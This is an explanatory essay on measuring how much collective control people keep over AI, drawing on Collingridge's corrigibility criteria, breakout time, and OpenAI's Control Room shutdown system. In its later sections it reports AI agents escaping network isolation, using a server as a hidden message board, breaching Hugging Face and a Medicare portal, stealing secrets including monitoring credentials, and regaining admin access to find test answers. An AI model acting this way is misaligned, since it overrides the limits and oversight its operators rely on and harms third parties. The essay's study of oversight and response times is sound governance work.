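# Measuring how much collective control over AI remains: reversibility, response time, intervention cost, breadth and contestability

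## What it means to have more or less control over AI

People can have more or less control over AI. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance have long asked whether humanity will keep control of AI as it grows more capable, or suffer what they usually call "loss of control". Public debate tends to treat this loss as all or nothing, but a smaller body of work tries to measure how much control people have at a given time. These proposals look at how quickly people can stop an AI system, what stopping it costs them, how much of the damage they can undo, how many of them are in a position to act, and how many AI-assisted decisions they can still challenge.

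Asking only whether a society can stop an AI system leaves out how long stopping it would take and how much it would cost. Suppose hospitals in two societies rely on the same AI system to set drug doses, and a faulty update causes ten wrong doses an hour in each country. In the first society, the health ministry can stop the system within an hour, and doctors go back to setting doses by hand. In the second, nobody kept the manual protocols and the nurses who knew them have retired, so switching the system off safely takes a year and costs a third of the government's budget. The fault persists in the meantime. Both societies can stop the system, but the first suffers about ten wrong doses and the second about 87,600.

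Even definitions of loss of control that seem binary involve degrees. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. But cost is a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't specify when a recovery becomes extremely costly. Gradual loss of control is even harder to describe in binary terms. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency, which he defines as their capacity to set and pursue what they value.

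### Control as setting and achieving goals

Measuring control requires a definition of it, which much of the literature on losing control does not give. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner was not in control of winning, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

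*Collective control* applies the same idea to groups. It is the ability of a group, up to humanity as a whole, to set goals for how people develop and use AI and to achieve them reliably. Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer to argue that humanity can set and achieve shared goals without a central authority or an agreed list of aims. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the ban took effect, and the layer began to recover.

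On this account, the four requirements for control include the ability of a group to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament cannot do this, however good its technology. Control also requires a working control loop, which is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop can fail after the sensing step. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly, and it killed her.

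The third requirement is *requisite variety*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances the surroundings produce. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. A ministry's control over AI can therefore be weaker in practice than on paper. It may have the legal power and the technical means to switch off a system on which every hospital depends, but never do it because the consequences would be too severe.

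Finally, the goals of the parts must be aligned closely enough with those of the whole. If a hospital's funding depends on keeping the dosing system running, its managers have a reason to resist the ministry's order to stop it. But rules that align the parts more tightly also limit how they can respond to surprises.

Chin and colleagues conclude that control is "not a binary state" and always depends on who holds it and at what level. Their example is a delivery driver who steals his truck. The company loses control of that delivery to the driver, but it can send a second truck, so a loss of control at a low level need not spread to higher levels. Similarly, an AI developer can steer its model easily while the public has no say in where the developer steers it.

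This identifies what a measure should capture but does not yet provide one. Chin and colleagues formalize their idea as a function that takes a goal and a system for achieving it and returns yes or no. Degrees of control therefore have to come from how many goals get a yes, for whom, and how "reliably" the system must achieve them. They leave the meaning of "reliably" to context, giving the example of equipment that must work 95% of the time. They also argue that nobody has absolute control, so nobody can reach the top of any scale.

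### Constraining the AI, or keeping the ability to act

Most writers use "loss of control" in a narrower sense, to mean that people can no longer constrain the AI itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions of this kind and found that they differ: some are based on the loss of reliable direction or oversight, and others on the lack of a clear path to regaining control.

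The narrower concept already has continuous measures. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on a combination of misaligned motives, capabilities that enable harm, and evasion of monitoring. Overall scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17, below the level the paper treats as substantial, and systems with similar totals sometimes had very different profiles. Such a score describes a model, but the two societies with the dosing system run the same model. They would get the same score, which would not measure any of the differences between them.

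The two concepts also differ in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions until these become too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene. Passive loss requires no misbehaviour by the AI. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control even without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

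The AI's behaviour also matters. Chin and colleagues concede that no amount of control over human institutions would be enough against a system able to undermine human oversight completely. A ministry's ability to halt a dosing system within one hour depends both on the ministry and on the system not resisting. If the system did resist, someone would have to measure the halt time again.

### Halting, redirecting, reversing and overseeing

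An *intervention* is any act that halts, redirects or undoes an AI system or its deployment, and some interventions can be much harder than others. *Halting* a system means stopping it, whether or not anyone undoes its effects. *Redirecting* it means changing what it does, or what people use it for, while it keeps running; for example, the ministry might cap every dose at a safe maximum. Undoing a deployment, or *reversal*, means restoring the options that existed before it, which in the second society requires retraining staff and rewriting protocols, though nothing can reverse the deaths of patients.

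Being able to stop something does not guarantee being able to reverse it. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can shut down its own service but cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Conversely, banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment that they failed to stop. Timing also matters, because a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what needs changing, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

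People also confuse control, in the everyday sense, with oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for work at the level of policy and governance, or after the fact. For example, a programmed limit on a fuel pump is control, and the pump runs too fast for a person to supervise it any other way. Audits, appeals and liability are forms of oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only if there is also some control, because detecting a problem is of little use to someone who has no way to stop it. Casper and Mindermann likewise list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act with some autonomy.

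The boundary between taking part in a process and overseeing it is partly a matter of choice. For example, an inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as part of the line or as someone overseeing it. Collective control includes both roles, because a group must be able to detect problems and act on them to achieve its goals.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple metric when nothing better exists. Suppose supervisors cover 90% of the systems in use, detect 80% of the failures in those, and remedy half of what they detect. They then remedy 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, of all failures, if failures are spread evenly across the systems. The formula shows which rate is weakest, but it leaves out time. A remedy after an hour counts the same as a remedy after a year, even though that is exactly how the two societies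 differ.

### What a measure has to specify

The claim that we can stop AI is too vague to measure. Anyone measuring control has to state whose control they mean, over which systems, against which disturbance and over what period.

When a single organisation does the reporting, it is easy to overlook who has control and over which systems. A developer may be able to halt a model on its own servers, but that doesn't enable a patient or a foreign government to halt it, and it doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. Considering a different disturbance can also reverse the conclusion about whether a system is under control. According to Chin and colleagues, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. They also point out that an organisation able to handle any one request may fail when a thousand arrive together, so a test with one faulty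 AI system gives little assurance about a thousand.

A measured response time depends on the period it covers. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, and when an incident occurred outside those hours, the French and Italians had to help. An average response time measured only during business hours would have looked excellent. Capacity also decays, so last year's figure may no longer hold.

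A usable claim about the first society would be specific enough to test and find false. An example would be that, during 2027, the health ministry can halt the dosing system in every public hospital within one hour of the first sign of a fault, at any time of day, even if all the hospitals report faults at once.

### Orderings, distances and thresholds

Numbers attached to control can mean different things. The weakest kind is an *ordering*, which only ranks cases from more to less. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, has numbered levels of autonomy. At Level 4 a system selects and executes actions independently within defined missions, while at Level 5 it adapts and directs itself across complex environments. People have less control at Level 5 than at Level 4, but the numbers don't show whether that step is larger than the one from 3 to 4. Averaging the levels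 is therefore meaningless. A force with half its systems at Level 1 and half at Level 5 can't be treated as equivalent to one with every system at Level 3. The three grades of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from deviation to strict, are also an ordering.

A *scale with meaningful distances* also lets us compare the sizes of differences. With hours, for example, the gap between one and two equals the gap between ten and eleven. A score written as a decimal may not have this property, so we can't conclude that a behavioural score of 0.12 means twice the danger of 0.06 without an argument that equal steps in the score are equal steps in danger.

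Even when response time is measured in hours, equal differences in time need not be equal differences in control. Suppose a fault starts with one patient and the number of patients it has reached doubles every hour. Responding after two hours instead of one raises the total from 2 to 4, while responding after eleven hours instead of ten raises it from 1,024 to 2,048. The same one-hour delay adds 512 times as many patients in the second case, so anyone who treats response time as an amount of control is assuming something about how harm grows.

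A *threshold* is a fixed line that divides states into pass and fail, and it can be set on either an ordering or a scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk thresholds as limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and trigger specific measures when exceeded. Reducing measurements to pass or fail loses detail. With a limit of 24 hours, response times of one hour and 23 hours both pass and 25 hours fails, although 23 is far closer to 25 than to one.

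### The candidate measures

No standard set of measures exists. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note the lack of widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. Five candidates cover most of what the dosing example brings up:

- *Response time* is the time from the first observable sign of a problem to the moment an intervention has taken full effect.
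- *Reversal cost* is what it takes to restore the options that existed before a deployment, with a separate count of the *residual loss*, the harm or lost options that remain after the best available reversal.
- *Intervention cost* is what people give up by halting or redirecting a system, including the cost of false alarms.
- *Breadth* is how many actors, and how independent of one another, are able to intervene.
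- *Contestability* is the share of decisions that someone affected can learn of, challenge and change in time for the change to matter.

All five measures mainly concern how well a society can achieve its goals, and much less how it sets them. Many people in a society could be able to halt any AI system within minutes and at low cost, while AI systems still shaped which options its leaders considered. A fast response time would not reveal this influence, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI agenda control and count among three ways AI reduces human agency.

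## Collingridge's criteria for decisions that are easy to correct

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge asked how quickly people can discover that a decision about a technology was a mistake, how much they lose in the meantime, and how quickly and cheaply they can correct the mistake. He had already developed measures of reversibility in his thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979), on the grounds that any decision may prove wrong.

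### The dilemma of control

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology. Often they can't do both at once. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". His example is the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but they couldn't have predicted air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the problems are plain, but change is difficult.

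Late change is difficult because of *entrenchment*, which Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes as growing interdependence. Other technologies come to rely on the first, so changing it means changing them too. This happened with the AI dosing system in the society whose hospitals could no longer set doses by hand.

The dilemma is stronger for some technologies than for others. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that a new technology may do harm in familiar ways, through flows of energy and materials that people can predict and regulate in advance. A data centre's demand for electricity and water is one example. The effect of AI agents on schools is much harder to foresee, because it depends on how teachers and pupils choose to use them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma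 to generative AI and notes that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

### What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting could solve the problem. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that nobody can ever prove a decision right, and that people choosing a new technology don't know enough to attach probabilities to its consequences. A decision is *highly corrigible* if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if its costs are small and can be eliminated quickly and cheaply.

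This definition has four components:

- the cost of monitoring, which is what people spend on looking for mistakes;
- the cost of the error, which is the harm it does while it lasts;
- the time to respond, which includes both discovering the mistake and correcting it;
- the cost of the remedy.

Suppose a faulty update to the dosing system does £5,000 of harm an hour. One hospital group checks a sample of doses by hand and keeps its nurses trained. It finds the fault after 10 hours, stops it 2 hours later and spends £40,000 on the remedy, so the mistake costs 12 × £5,000 + £40,000 = £100,000. Another group does neither. It finds the fault after 500 hours, then needs another 1,500 hours and £10 million to replace the system safely. Its mistake costs 2,000 × £5,000 + £10 million = £20 million, which is 200 times as much.

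Collingridge's criterion includes the time before a fault becomes observable, which a measure of response time can miss. Response time runs from the first observable sign of a problem, so a fault that stays invisible for six months and then takes ten minutes to fix has a response time of ten minutes. By Collingridge's standard, the decision to install the faulty system was still hard to correct, because nobody could discover the mistake quickly.

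In AI safety, "corrigibility" usually refers to an AI system's disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its operators, as *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Collingridge used the word to describe human decisions. The decision to rely on a dosing system can be nearly impossible to correct even if the system never resists being switched off.

### Correcting errors and changing course

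Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that Collingridge distinguished corrigibility from *controllability*. Corrigibility is how easily people can correct specific errors, while controllability is the broader matter of how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can change the direction of a technology's development. For example, a health ministry that can fix any faulty dose within an hour may still be unable to move its hospitals away from AI dosing altogether.

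Collingridge treated three pieces of advice as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. However, keeping options open makes a decision easy to correct only if people can switch to those options quickly and cheaply. A hospital with three rival suppliers has kept its options open, but if switching takes a year, its decision is not easy to correct.

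Collingridge also insisted that flexibility costs money. The hospital group that caught the fault after 10 hours had been paying for manual checks and training all along. His term "control cost" can obscure this spending. Genus and Stirling take it to mean the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, which is low when a system is easy to control. But in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge writes that people usually pay for controllability with *high* control costs. The two statements are compatible only if the second means what people spend in advance to keep later remedies cheap. Any measure has to count the two amounts separately, since a society can reduce one by increasing the other.

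Collingridge advised people to prefer options with low fixed costs when they can't estimate the cost of a remedy in advance. They then lose less of the money already spent if the decision turns out to be a mistake.

### Warning signs in data centres and software agents

Collingridge identified four features that suggest a technology will be inflexible, even before anyone knows what will go wrong: long lead times, large units, capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. He drew them from case studies including nuclear power, system-built high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These features may make a technology cheaper to run, but they make mistakes slower and more expensive to correct. The table applies them to a frontier data centre, where a developer trains and runs its most capable models, and to a software agent.

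| Warning sign | Frontier data centre | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Often years to plan, build and connect to the grid | Often minutes to install, longer to adapt to a task |
| Large unit size | One site can hold much of a developer's computing power | Each copy is small, but there can be very many |
| Capital intensity | Very high, with much of the money sunk | Low for a user who rents or downloads it |
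| Special infrastructure | Specialised chips, power supply and cooling | None of its own on a user's computer; a data centre if the developer hosts it |

By all four signs, the data centre is inflexible and the agent is flexible, which fairly describes how hard it is to change course with each. A government that regrets the location of a data centre can't move it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a data centre can remain useful after a downturn in AI, while its processors, power contracts or location lose value. The processors also depreciate quickly, so buying them by mistake is costly, but the commitment is short because the owner soon has to decide whether to buy more.

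Large investments can also make a mistake harder to detect. Collingridge described a *hedging circle* in energy planning. Planners play safe by forecasting high growth in demand, and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which appears to confirm the forecast. The same could happen with data centres if their owners cut prices to fill spare capacity and treated the extra use as proof that they had been right to build.

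The comparison can reverse when a system has to be halted. An operator can cut the power to a data centre at one site. If 100,000 organisations each run a copy of a faulty agent and 99% of them install a correction within a day, 1,000 copies remain faulty. If the agent runs only on its developer's servers, a single change there can correct every copy. The hosted agent is easier to stop because it depends on special infrastructure, which Collingridge counted as a sign of inflexibility.

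Parson's history of risk regulation supports this. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a prime example of his dilemma, yet Parson counts it, along with civil aviation, among the successes of risk management. He estimates that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause about 4,000 cancer deaths, compared with 13,200 deaths from US coal-fired power in 2010 alone. He attributes the success partly to competent organisations running relatively few facilities, or highly standardised ones, with monitoring and several layers of protection built in. He expects cheap and widely distributed capabilities, such as gene-editing kits that cost about $200, to be difficult to manage, and he includes AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because they are hard to define.

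Parson's evidence is about preventing accidents, so it does not refute Collingridge. A country can run its reactors safely and still find it slow and expensive to give up nuclear power. However, the evidence shows that the four signs can't serve as a general measure of control. They help predict the cost of changing course, but they can be misleading about how easily someone can stop or supervise a system.

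Collingridge's criteria also don't cover a kind of entrenchment common in software. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) lists what an essential public service may have to do to leave its cloud provider: rewrite applications, transfer large datasets, replace identity and monitoring services, rebuild its customised models and retrain staff. An agent connected to all these systems could be small, cheap and quick to install, but still very hard to remove.

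### Croy's objections

Collingridge's argument depends on people being able to judge a technology's flexibility early, from the system alone. He accepted that they can't predict how a technology will interact with its surroundings, and so can't compare the eventual benefits and drawbacks of two technologies. Since mistakes are inevitable, he thought they should choose the more flexible system and accept the disadvantages that come with flexibility. Croy criticizes several parts of this argument.

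Collingridge argues that people can't estimate the costs of correction early in a technology's life. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because people lacked the foresight and the instruments. The cost of the pollution itself was also unknown. Without such estimates, a developer can't tell which design is the most corrigible, or how much of the budget to spend on corrigibility.

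This objection is strongest for the cost of monitoring and the cost of the error. Part of the response time is easier to measure. A ministry can switch off the dosing system in one hospital as a drill and record how long doctors take to return safely to manual dosing. It can do this without knowing which fault will eventually make the switch necessary, but it has to repeat the drill because the capacity to respond decays.

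Croy also objects to the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number remaining is always practically infinite, so maximising it makes no sense. People want *desirable* options, and they need to predict the future to know which those will be. Suppose one hospital has five AI suppliers and no manual procedure, while another has one supplier and a working manual procedure. The first has more options, but if all five suppliers use the same faulty model, the second is safer.

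Checking a short list of alternatives avoids the problem of infinite options. Tran proposes asking whether a feasible alternative to a technology remains in technical, contractual and organisational terms, which he calls "retained option value". For example, a hospital can check whether its manual procedure still works without counting every possible future. Someone still has to decide which alternatives to check, so Croy is right that this takes some prediction.

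Croy's remaining objection is that mistakes may be rare or trivial, so their inevitability doesn't justify paying to correct them. Suppose manual checks and training cost the first hospital group £2 million a year and save it £19.9 million, the difference between the two groups' losses, each time the fault occurs. They pay for themselves if the fault occurs at least once every ten years or so. If it occurs once in 50 years, the group spends £100 million to save £19.9 million. He adds that when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, people can reasonably choose a less flexible approach.

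This objection succeeds against Collingridge's original argument, which ruled out the predictions needed to justify paying for flexibility. Paying for it can still be justified when people have some idea of the danger. The hospital group only needs to judge whether faults are likely to occur more than once a decade, not know their exact frequency. If the saving were ten times as large, one fault a century would be enough.

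### What remains of the criteria

Croy wanted to improve the case for corrigibility, starting from the observation that the ability to predict comes in degrees. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of cars in general. Croy recommends that developers who know very little pursue a variety of approaches and make sure that some are corrigible. As they learn more, they can argue for particular approaches, and evidence of specific dangers can justify slower development and more spending on flexibility.

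Collingridge applied this to educational software by comparing systems that make decisions in place of teachers with systems that inform teachers' own decisions. He considered the second kind easier to correct, unless computers came to match human judgement and learning. Computers now do so on many tasks, which weakens this part of his argument. There is still a case for leaving decisions with teachers, because teachers who regularly make them are better prepared to take over when the software fails.

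Croy's repair lets a society switch to an alternative when one technology disappoints, but it offers little protection if one of the alternatives does irreversible harm. If nine AI developers keep their models on their own servers and a tenth publishes its weights, the other nine developers' caution doesn't help anyone recall the tenth model. Requiring every technology to be corrigible would solve this problem, but Liebert and Schmidt (2010) warn in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could mean that nobody develops new technologies at all.

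Collingridge favoured small steps, with continued monitoring after each one, but Genus and Stirling also note that problems such as climate change seem to require rapid change on a large scale. They argue that small steps can have large cumulative effects, though they accept that the tension remains. Attempts to control AI face the same tension, because shutting down a system on which a whole economy relies would itself be a large step, and possibly a hard one to reverse.

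One criticism is that the word "control" makes technology sound like a machine that someone steers from outside. Developers, regulators and users all influence a technology from within, and they may want different things. Collingridge hoped to involve people whom technological decisions usually leave out, but he did not explain how to identify everyone affected or how to give them real influence over more powerful interests.

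This omission matters for measurement because a mistake can harm people other than those who pay to correct it. A developer may be able to restore an earlier version of its dosing model for almost nothing, while patients bear the harm from the faulty one. A low cost of remedy for the developer is therefore not evidence that patients have much control. Tran adds that evidence of a mistake must reach a body with the authority to require a response and carry out the correction. He examined OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators for the United States, China and France, and found that they largely don't measure how well correction works or how feasible exit is.

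## How long it takes to halt or redirect AI

A useful measurement has to divide response time into stages, because the same total can reflect different problems. In a nine-hour response, people may have spent nearly all of that time realizing that something was wrong and then stopped the system in a minute, which means they need better monitoring. If they realized it at once and spent the nine hours getting the system to stop, they need a better shutdown mechanism.

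### From the first sign to the last effect

Suppose a faulty update reaches the AI dosing system one morning, and the ministry halts it the same day:

| Event | Time | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| A sign appears: the first wrong dose enters a patient's record | 08:00 | – |
| Someone notices it: a nurse queries the dose | 09:30 | 1 h 30 min |
| Someone grasps its significance: a pharmacist finds the same error in 40 records | 13:00 | 3 h 30 min |
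| Someone with authority decides: the ministry orders a halt | 14:00 | 1 h |
| The order arrives at every hospital | 14:30 | 30 min |
| The system stops | 14:31 | 1 min |
| Downstream effects stop: nurses reset the last pump running on a wrong dose | 17:00 | 2 h 29 min |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a one-minute stop, but that minute is about 0.2% of the response time. An instant switch would save one minute, while a pharmacist who found the pattern in one hour would save two and a half hours.

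Automation can remove some stages. If the system stops itself whenever a dose exceeds a fixed limit, nobody has to notice the dose, interpret it or decide anything, though the hospital must tolerate some false alarms. Redirecting a system usually adds a stage, because someone has to design and test the change first.

People sometimes fail to use a stop control that works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop machines and AI systems, describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and the steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Passengers went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Almost all of the delay came before anyone decided to act, even though anyone may press such a button and nobody needs training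 to see the danger.

### Response time and the speed of harm

Whether nine hours is fast depends on how quickly the harm grows. When a faulty system produces ten wrong doses an hour, doubling the response time doubles the number of wrong doses. Other harms grow faster the longer they continue. For example, an AI agent that breaks into one computer may find passwords there that open several more.

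Suppose the number of compromised computers doubles every six hours. After *t* hours it is 2^(*t*/6) times the initial number. A response that takes 24 hours therefore has to deal with 2^4 = 16 times as many compromised computers as there were at the start, and one that takes 48 hours has to deal with 2^8 = 256 times as many.

When a problem grows exponentially, each stage of the response multiplies its size. Suppose the problem doubles every six hours and the 48-hour response consists of 18 hours to notice it, 18 to understand it, six to decide what to do and six to stop the agent. The problem grows by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2 during these stages, or 256 in total. Reducing the last stage to a few seconds would halve the total to 128. Noticing the problem in six hours instead of 18 would reduce it to 64.

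How much a delay matters depends on how many times the problem doubles before the response takes full effect. If the problem doubles once a week, it grows by about 10% during a 24-hour response. If it doubles every six hours, it grows to 16 times its initial size, and if more capable AI shortens the doubling time to three hours, it grows to 256 times. People would then have less control than before, even though their measured response time had not changed.

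Exponential growth can't go on forever, because there are only so many computers to compromise. Some harms also happen all at once, such as when someone copies a secret file or publishes a model's weights. Responding faster afterward makes little difference, so the response has to come beforehand.

Nuclear inspectors have long compared a state's *breakout time*, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, with the time other governments would need to discover the attempt and respond. The US government estimated that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, giving other governments more time to act. Breakout time does not include the time needed to build the bomb itself.

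The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its timeliness goals on similar grounds. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within one month, the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year. The goals are shorter for materials that a state could turn into a weapon sooner, but they match those conversion times only loosely. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late.

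A similar goal for AI would require an estimate of how long a system needs to do serious harm. Nuclear inspectors can base their estimate on a state's uranium stock and centrifuges, but nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate how soon an AI agent will find an unknown weakness in a network.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

The fastest response time that an AI developer has published covers only the last step, from the decision to intervene until the model stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, such as training runs and tests, and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists Control Room among the company's safeguards.

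To stop a job, monitoring software sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission to run, and refuse if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into each program, because the check happens on the servers. If Control Room itself fails, the servers refuse requests by default.

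The figure applies to research on OpenAI's most capable models. The company's public services use separate arrangements. The starting point is somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI counts from the decision to intervene, while 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts from the moment Control Room receives the order, so the two versions differ by however long the order takes to arrive. Both stop counting when the model stops producing output. A message an agent has already sent, or a program it has started on another company's computer, may continue to have effects after that.

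An incident on 20 September 2026 gives timings for the earlier stages. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, so the total response time was about 2 hours 42 minutes.

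Control Room's 35-second stop would have saved nearly all of those two and a half hours if the staff decided immediately to end the run and then struggled to do it, but very little if they spent most of that time working out whether the alert was serious.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

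Under this rule, continued uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas staff who need proof of danger before they can act may investigate for hours. Including the 35-second stop, the maximum total time is just over an hour. In September, the alert came well within its limit, but if it belonged to the most serious category, the pause came two hours too late. The limits also have no effect on activity that the monitoring misses, because the clock starts only when monitoring detects something.

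### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on their ability to exploit security flaws and were looking for the answers. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes an unusually detailed timeline, which shows that staff saw several warning signs before the break-in.

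Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an internal software server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to the agents and their message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The server failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took the server offline. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

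The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests on 19 July, after another alert. They shut down the last running copy of the models involved on 29 July. The length of the response therefore depends on which sign starts the clock, and on what counts as the end:

| Sign | Until staff began to stop the tests | Until staff shut down the last copy |
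|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: a team sees the message board and unauthorised internet access | About 54 days | About 64 days |
| 27 June: alert about suspicious network activity | About 22 days | About 32 days |
| 5 July: alert after the server fails | About 14 days | About 24 days |
| 19 July: alert about unusual account activity | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 10 days |

Even 54 days may understate the response time. Agents had written their first unexpected file to the server on 20 April. If an "observable" sign includes anything a thorough search of the records would have found, the response took about 90 days. A definition of response time has to specify how thoroughly people should have been looking.

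Most of the delay came after people had noticed something. The staff on call in June knew about the message board and had the means to stop the test. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the agents' communication. A UN-mandated scientific panel found that engineers understood the wider significance of what they had seen in May only after an audit in July (cited in Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

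The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers about 88 hours after they regained access to the internet. OpenAI's next alert took about three times as long, coming eleven and a half days after they regained access. Detection was much too slow by the standard of breakout time. A decision to stop the test after the June alert would have come two weeks before the agents ran those first commands.

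Even the last response took five and a half hours. While responders investigated the alert on 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. They solved the test problem at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before staff began stopping the tests.

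Stopping an agent didn't always stop its effects. The agents that broke into the server in mid-July left behind material for forging administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Responders deleted the new administrator account early the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the tests.

People outside the company, including those whose data its systems have reached, may have to wait even longer to respond. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government was not told until September, as *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government therefore couldn't begin its own response for at least two months. The right fix depends on whether OpenAI was slow to discover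 the breach or slow to disclose it.

### Time to build and time to check

Understanding a new model takes longer than understanding an alert. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of their most advanced systems. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They don't call this "time to understand" because the work of understanding a model may never be finished.

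Rosenbacke and colleagues call the comparison between the time needed to check a model and the time needed to build it "a warning indicator, not a natural threshold". They see no reason why a good review must be quicker than training, and they reject the idea that people lose control once it takes longer. They are more concerned about *review debt*, which builds up when a developer trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important problems in the previous one.

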